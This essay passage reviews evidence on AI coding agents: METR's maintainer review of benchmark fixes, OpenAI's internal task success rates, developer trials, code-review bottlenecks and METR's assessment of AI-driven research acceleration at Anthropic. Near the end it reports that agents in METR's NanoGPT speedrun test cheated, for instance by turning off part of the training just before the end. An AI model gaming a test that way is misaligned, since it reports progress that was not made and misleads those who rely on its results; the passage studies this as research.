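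METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. It mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about which changes are good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 55 of 100 problems and the maintainers accept 21 of its fixes, its adjusted score is 21 / 0.68, or about 31.

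Adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

Some of the rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't properly solve the reported problem. For example, an agent could make the voucher test pass by adding a second date calculation next to one the shop already has, which would make later changes harder. It could also change a shared function and put the wrong dates on invoices, which would hurt customers immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

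METR does not conclude that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The human fixes may have had an advantage if maintainers recognised any of them. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' job easier.

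A rejected fix can still save time. In an earlier and smaller study, METR (2025) estimated that changes which passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original human versions took. METR calls this estimate very rough, and the changes were much larger than those in the 2026 study, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17.

It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and reviewers' acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show that the gap is widening.

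SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing, partly because the best models solve most of it. Tessl, which sells tools for building software with agents, wrote in 2026 that design issues now limited how well the benchmark measured progress among the best models. The Decoder wrote in *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that it "is (or was)" one of the most important in its field. If automatic tests do all the grading, harder benchmarks such as FrontierSWE v2 can also overstate how much of the agents' code reviewers would accept. The newest model in METR's review is over a year old, so the rejection rate is probably out of date, and maintainers would need to do a new review to show by how much.

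### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have more recent data, about work that their staff actually wanted done. OpenAI reported that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The type of work mattered even more than its length, according to figures from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

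| Task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Agents did better at monitoring and explaining than at building. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the same pattern in broader categories. Between August and October, success rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks staff delegate. Two companies using the same model could report very different rates if one mostly has its agents monitor training runs and the other has them write inference code.

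These rates are estimates. OpenAI said in September that it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks with evidence of success or failure, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method in November, so some of these details may have changed.

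Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. If 20 of every 100 tasks had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier could also mistake faulty work for a success. TechRadar notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

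Counting only unaided success understates what researchers and agents achieve together. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who points out a wrong assumption after ten minutes and gets a finished program that afternoon has still saved most of a day.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam's case against the forecasts rests on OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes. Naam's figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, adjusted upward for impossible or ambiguous requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

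For comparison, Naam used his rule of thumb for the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the models' 80% time horizons on METR's tasks. His estimates were about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's. The rule of thumb probably accounts for little of this gap, because Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about four hours on METR's chart, and nine hours is only a little over one doubling from there.

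OpenAI's published rates also support Naam's figure of 16 minutes. Applying METR's formula to the October success rates of 46% and 35%, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two task ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation doesn't adjust for bad requests and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. But the result makes an 80% horizon of several hours very unlikely for the work OpenAI measured.

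An hour may not mean the same thing in the two sets of data. METR times capable newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour task on METR's scale could then take an OpenAI engineer 54 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. But ten is the top of the range, and if insiders were only three times as fast, an elevenfold gap would remain. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's time estimates reflect an insider's speed, because nobody timed people on these tasks.

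Impossible requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If nobody could complete one request in ten, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's October rates, agents reach 89% only on tasks about a third as long as those they complete 80% of the time. Naam has already allowed for such requests at OpenAI, but apparently not at Google. The same correction would raise Google's horizon from nine minutes to about 26 and cut the gap from 41-fold to about fourteenfold. If insiders were also ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gap would almost disappear.

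Staff may also delegate harder tasks as the models improve, as OpenAI warned. For example, researchers might at first give agents only routine three-hour tasks, of which the agents complete half. If a better model then completes 70% of the routine tasks, the researchers might start giving it an equal number of difficult ones, of which it completes 20%. The overall success rate would fall to 45% even though the new model is better, making OpenAI's progress look slower than it was. Progress could also look faster than it was if staff learn which tasks suit agents and stop giving them the rest.

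Together, these differences could explain most of the gap, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Some of the gap probably reflects a real weakness. Lee points out that in real workplaces the task is sometimes unclear, goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. So Naam is right that a nine-hour horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with nine hours of company work, but 33 is too uncertain to use as a conversion rate.

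Whether the gap grows matters more for forecasts than how large it is. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would delay any given ability by about a year and a half. The delay would keep getting longer if horizons grew much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

In OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon. Putting the March success rates of 23% and 13% into the same formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown by only about three minutes. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and concludes that the gap is widening.

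That conclusion is much weaker at 50% success, where growth was only somewhat slower than METR's. Impossible requests and broken tools may explain part of the difference between the 50% and 80% results, because they cause failures even on short tasks, however good the model is. But the slower growth at 80% is still more relevant to unsupervised work.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful despite these failures. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. But these answers reflect the researchers' own impressions, and people have misjudged their own speed before.

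### What METR's trials can and cannot show

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) reports that the developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. They first estimated how long each task would take. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI, so they couldn't save it for the easiest ones.

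With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, and that gap is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains. The slowdown itself is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed, because the best models of the time solved only about half of SWE-bench Verified and the developers were experts on code they already knew well.

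METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable for another reason.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited.

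One developer avoided submitting issues to the trial that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such issues can make the measured saving much too small. For example, a developer might have eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. If the developer submits only the two-hour tasks, the measured saving is 10%. With all ten tasks, the total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%.

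The larger figure can also be misleading, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either of those issues. The benefit would then be the value of the two extra fixes, which could be far less than the value of 36 hours of skilled work.

METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit of AI, and that developers were faster with it in early 2026 than a year before. It also calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster. The two trials therefore make it unlikely that the slowdown of early 2025 persisted, but they can't show how much today's agents change developers' speed.

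### More code without clearly more features

A company may not finish more software even if every developer works faster. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study of this question by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, covering more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees. Their data come from a platform that tracks engineering work and run from 2021 to March 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

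Chen and Stratton used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how companies changed after adopting AI with how other companies changed over the same period. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they worked out when each company began using AI from direct measurements of AI use and from GitHub activity. The comparison removes trends that affect all companies alike, but not the effect of anything else a company changed when it adopted agents, such as hiring more developers. By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so very few remained for comparison.

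After companies introduced agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 23% more pull requests. But they did not complete significantly more of the tasks and major features recorded in their planning systems. Chen and Stratton also found no change in the size or complexity of those items, which makes it less likely that companies were completing the same number of larger ones.

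There may be a real effect even though the result isn't statistically significant, because completed features vary a lot from month to month and that variation could easily hide a rise of a few percent. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, suggests that companies may have spent the time saved on work that a count of features misses, such as extra testing or repairs to old code. The finding is strong evidence against 30% more code meaning 30% more features, but weaker evidence that agents brought customers no benefit.

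Other data show an even wider gap between code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) is the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that developers using agents that edited code alongside them wrote 741% more lines and opened 65% more pull requests, but released only 20% more software. For agents that work on their own, Vaughan (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reports a 180% increase in commits, compared with the 30% rise in releases.

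Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link", meaning that the slowest necessary step limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI work is useless without extra human work, while a high value would mean that one can easily replace the other. If both matter equally at the start, a standard production formula with this elasticity is

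*Y* = (½ · *A*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the work agents do and *H* is the work people do, and all three start at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by eight raises output by 26%, and no further increase in *A* can add even one more percentage point.

The formula also shows that modest results so far don't guarantee modest results later. Once agents do eight times as much, doubling how much people can handle almost doubles output, from 1.26 to 2.5. Better tools for reviewing and testing could therefore turn more of the existing increase in coding speed into output. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect AI to address these bottlenecks as it improves.

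### Why review takes longer

After the companies Chen and Stratton studied adopted AI agents, the average time between opening and merging a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each pull request. In response, the companies increased the share of employees who reviewed code by 14%.

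More requests alone can cause a delay of this size. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a change spends waiting and under review is 1 divided by the number of changes reviewers can handle per day minus the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle ten a day and six arrive, the average is 1 / (10 − 6), or 0.25 days. If 23% more arrive, it rises to 0.38 days, which is 53% longer, even though reviewers still have spare time and the code is no worse. The doubling in requests for changes suggests that the code at many companies had also become worse, or at least that reviewers had become more suspicious of it.

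But a longer queue doesn't necessarily reduce output. In the example, reviewers still approve 23% more changes per day, though each change arrives later. The extra three and a half days at Chen and Stratton's companies therefore can't alone explain why the number of features did not increase. Either each feature now takes more changes, perhaps because people have to repair the first attempt, or features depend on something other than code.

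Data from the software analytics company Faros AI are consistent with both explanations. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams that used AI heavily in 2025 merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. That is about 64% more merged pull requests per task. Their reviews took 91% longer, and their average pull request was more than twice as large. Faros sells software for measuring these effects, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. Still, reviewers at these teams merged far more code than before, and most of the increase did not become additional finished tasks.

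*Queue & AI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from producing work to verifying it. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, reported by IT Brew, 85% agreed. But the Microsoft survey found that developers spend only about a ninth of their week writing new code, and much of their other work isn't review either. Teams also have to find out what customers want, agree on a design and coordinate the release. Jellyfish lists these steps among the possible reasons faster coding had not produced more features.

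Not all the evidence shows slower reviews. Jellyfish described a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which used data from 500 companies and found that code was moving through the pipeline faster, although the number of features had not increased. A talk published by AI Engineer (2025), based on 20 million pull requests, also reported that pull requests had become more numerous and were merging faster. Autonomous agents accounted for less than 0.2% of the pull requests in its data. Tools that help a person write code may therefore speed up review, while agents that submit large amounts of code slow it down. Differences between the samples could also explain the conflicting results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research in which agents' pull requests merged faster than others, but projects accepted fewer of them.

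AI can take over part of the checking. By March 2026, 80% of Chen and Stratton's companies used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments and took part in about 11% of pull requests. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the two researchers expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if agents' code improves enough to need less checking, but that they had not seen this in their data. A company could also shorten the queue immediately by checking less carefully. That would improve its merge times but not its software, so merge times need to be read together with later repairs.

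### A trial that could settle the rest

The maintainers' rejections, OpenAI's failed tasks and the extra review comments partly reflect the same faults in agents' code, so multiplying these results would count those faults several times. Together, the results show that benchmark scores overstate how much usable work agents do on their own, and that by early 2026 companies had not clearly turned extra code into extra features. It is uncertain whether that is still true, because OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in the seven months after Chen and Stratton's data start to run out.

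A fairly small study could resolve Naam's dispute with the forecasters. An AI company could draw a random sample of the tasks its staff gave to agents, remove the impossible ones, and time both insiders and capable newcomers on the rest. It could then run several generations of models on the same sample to measure how fast they are improving at real work, without changes in the tasks staff assign affecting the comparison.

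To find out whether agents produce more finished software, companies would have to randomise whole teams rather than individual developers. Developers share code and reviewers, so one person's agents can slow down a colleague who works without them. Few teams would now agree to give up AI, so a company could let everyone keep the older agents and give a new model to randomly chosen teams six months before the others. It could then count the features that customers use and the repairs those features later need.

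A large company could run such a trial. If teams' output normally varies by about 40% around the average, 64 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in completed features. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 256 teams in each group. If the teams with the newer model wrote much more code but finished no more features, that would be the strongest support yet for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of software engineering. If completed features rose almost as fast as code, the flat results up to March 2026 would look like a temporary stage of adoption.

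## Whether automated coding speeds up AI research itself

Slow adoption in ordinary companies would matter much less if coding agents were already speeding up the development of better agents. An AI company can use a new model months before its customers can, on work its own staff understand. The best outside evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, but its public version omits most of the key data, and others attribute part of the acceleration it found to spending on chips.

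### Why tenfold coding is not tenfold research

Faster coding shortens only part of AI research. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer, gives the overall effect. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same,

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Suppose agents make 60% of a 100-day project ten times faster. That part now takes 6 days instead of 60, and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would take 40 days, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. If coding filled 11% of the time, as it did for the developers in the Microsoft survey, making it ten times faster would speed up the whole project by only about 11%.

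The work that agents don't speed up soon takes most of a project's time. In the 46-day project it takes 87% of the time, so doubling the agents' speed again would save three days, while doing the rest of the work in a quarter less time would save ten.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. But when AI makes code easier to produce, researchers write more of it, for example to run extra checks or build better tools for viewing results. The extra code has some value, but often less than the work they would have done anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

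Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the gain must still be large. Under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone would have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. For example, suppose research output grows with the cube root of the amount of useful code. Eight times the code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. If half of the code were padding, useful code would increase only fourfold, and research output would be about 1.6 times as high. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

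### When the loop keeps itself going

AI could double the pace of research once and then not speed it up any further. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement slows it down.

One measure of this is *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research and chips for experiments are not a constraint, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

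| Value of *r* | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Even when ideas get harder to find, as they usually do, *r* can still be above 1. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. That is about 4.2 doublings of research effort, and transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same roughly four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore produced almost five doublings of transistors. AI software has a much shorter history, so its *r* is much harder to estimate.

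Chips for experiments raise the bar. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a formula that gives researchers slightly more weight than chips:

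software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here ten times the compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast, well below the Gemini researcher's guess. Doubling the labour on a fixed stock of chips makes progress only 46% faster. With these figures, progress accelerates by itself only if *r* is above about 1.8. If the Gemini researcher is right about compute, the threshold would be about 3.3.

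Research judgement can ease this constraint, because someone who picks more informative experiments learns more from the same chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, where the loop leads to superintelligence, much depends on how soon AI acquires this skill. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a less explosive model, in which returns to research are rising but have not yet reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In that model, automated research may do little for the economy if it mostly improves narrow abilities, such as AI research itself.

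Rising returns could still push the loop past the threshold later, so the two models may disagree more about timing than about where progress ends up. Dates also depend on how a model is built. In February 2026 Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters, and METR's *Notes* report that the simplified model reaches 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The AI Futures forecasters gave a much earlier date, 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but they chose it after seeing METR's study.

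### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

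Anthropic gave METR far more access than outsiders normally get. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently models learned in each stage of training, and figures for training compute, headcount, code and spending on agents. METR also saw staff surveys, internal forecasts and documents about research that agents had done on their own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

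METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical method called item response theory estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

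Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Doubling the rate of progress on an index doesn't necessarily double the rate at which models become more useful, but it could make time horizons grow much faster. Under Naam's rule of thumb for the public index, every five points double the 80% time horizon. If the same were true of AECI, gaining points twice as fast would halve the time horizon's doubling time.

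The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. These scores make it hard to argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and no lasting change in pace, which, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could conclude. They also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Claude Haiku 5.5.

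The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation.

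METR weighed this evidence together with evidence it could not publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence. They had at first expected no such acceleration, because research normally has diminishing returns and progress had depended on adding computing power.

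METR lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and because the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR also found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Having enough chips and data to keep improving would not guarantee that the pace keeps rising. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration, but the material Anthropic removed includes the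 evidence METR used to judge this.

### Why METR discounted reports of 12-fold productivity

In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered without much thought, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

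A 12-fold speed-up of the whole company would be hard to achieve. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its part of the work instantly, the rest could take up at most a twelfth of the original time, or about 8%. Meetings alone took up more than that in the Microsoft survey.

The staff could be partly right about their own work without contradicting METR's estimate. In Greenblatt's formula, with research compute fixed, 12 times the labour makes progress 3.9 times as fast, which exceeds even the high figure that would not surprise METR. Doubling the pace takes only about 3.5 times the labour, so AI alone could still have doubled the pace of Anthropic's research even if the staff were overstating their productivity more than threefold.

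People may also be reporting how much faster they work, when the more useful measure is how much more value they produce. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. With AI, an analyst might take one hour instead of three to make a set of charts that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past.

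METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report, judging that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions coarse. Greenblatt also doubted a later claim that Mythos had made the company's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one natural reading, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by a factor of only about 1.6.

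### What Anthropic removed

METR gave a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

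Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since other developers would want to copy a method that doubles research speed. But it doesn't explain why outsiders can't have coarser figures, such as the growth of research compute indexed to a starting value of 100.

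Publishing all the evidence would have let other specialists test METR's interpretation against their own. It would not have ended the argument, because much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

Some details of the process are also relevant to how much to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

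METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

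### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). With the same share, AI alone would have sped up progress 1.24 times if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and 2.6 times if it were 3. The share is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

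METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, companies also use chips to test ideas before a training run, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's estimate gives this too little weight. Tadepalli points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this would bring AI's direct share below 50%.

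Greenblatt's formula shows where such a figure comes from. If Anthropic's effective research labour and research compute both doubled, progress would double. The extra labour alone would speed up progress by 46%, and the extra compute alone by 37%. The remaining 17 percentage points come from increasing both together. AI's share of the gain is therefore 46% if all of this joint gain is credited to compute, and 63% if all of it is credited to AI.

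The 63% share is the right one for estimating what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI assistants but kept its chips, and the 46% share for estimating what the assistants would have achieved without extra chips. If the company bought the chips because of AI's success, part of the compute's contribution is also an indirect effect of AI. Tadepalli's argument still implies that limits on research compute could slow progress considerably, even with very capable agents.

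The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have also approached the question through spending and inputs. This accounting helps in interpreting an index of capabilities, because a company that hires more people, buys more chips and pays for more training data should improve its models faster even if nobody has become more productive. Only progress beyond what the extra inputs would normally produce is evidence that research itself has become more efficient. But normal growth in inputs doesn't explain an acceleration, since Anthropic was presumably also adding people and chips before October 2025. To explain one, the accounting needs to show that inputs grew faster than before or that each addition achieved more.

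New methods can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. AI assistants may have helped develop such methods, but a better method raises the scores whether or not they helped.

Catching up can also look like acceleration. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. If the leading models gain 10 points a year and a company that starts 5 points behind draws level by the end of the year, its score rises by 15 points, 1.5 times the leaders' pace, even though the leaders have not sped up. METR's lower figure of 1.4 across all developers would fit some of Anthropic's acceleration being catch-up, but it would also fit a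 real acceleration that had gone further at Anthropic than elsewhere.

### Who chooses the ideas and who runs the experiments

METR's interviewees said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They said it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they described "signs of life". OpenAI likewise reports that most core ideas still came from people, and its agents finished without help fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them.

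Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate may overstate or understate Claude's role. If the estimate is right, and the share reflects how long the work would take people, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times, even if Claude's 26% took no human time.

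That is less than the factor of 1.7 implied by METR's estimate, but it leaves out AI's help with the other 74%. If AI also made that part 27% faster, the total would reach 1.7. The two companies' accounts of AI as an assistant are therefore compatible with a large acceleration. In Mowshowitz's article, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is not much harder to hand over to Claude, which six months of data can't show.

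METR has also tested what agents can do without people. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget above which people make more progress than agents for the same money. The budget includes the cost of labour, running the agents and computing for experiments. Agents often make cheap early gains and then get stuck, while people keep finding improvements.

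METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest is useful because it involves real AI research on a small scale, and METR could use its public record to roughly estimate how much human effort each improvement took. METR estimated that by then people needed about $2,500 of labour to make training another 1% faster.

Agents received up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%, so even the best agent kept up with people only for a very small improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these budgets with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest. An expert admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but called most of the agents' other changes parameter tweaking. The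 agents also cheated several times, for instance by turning off part of the training just before the end.

The newest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are well behind the models Anthropic was using in October. The contest may also be unusually hard for agents, because many skilled people had already taken the easy improvements. So the result is good evidence that agents of that generation could not carry on AI research by themselves, but it doesn't show how much they helped the people who used them.

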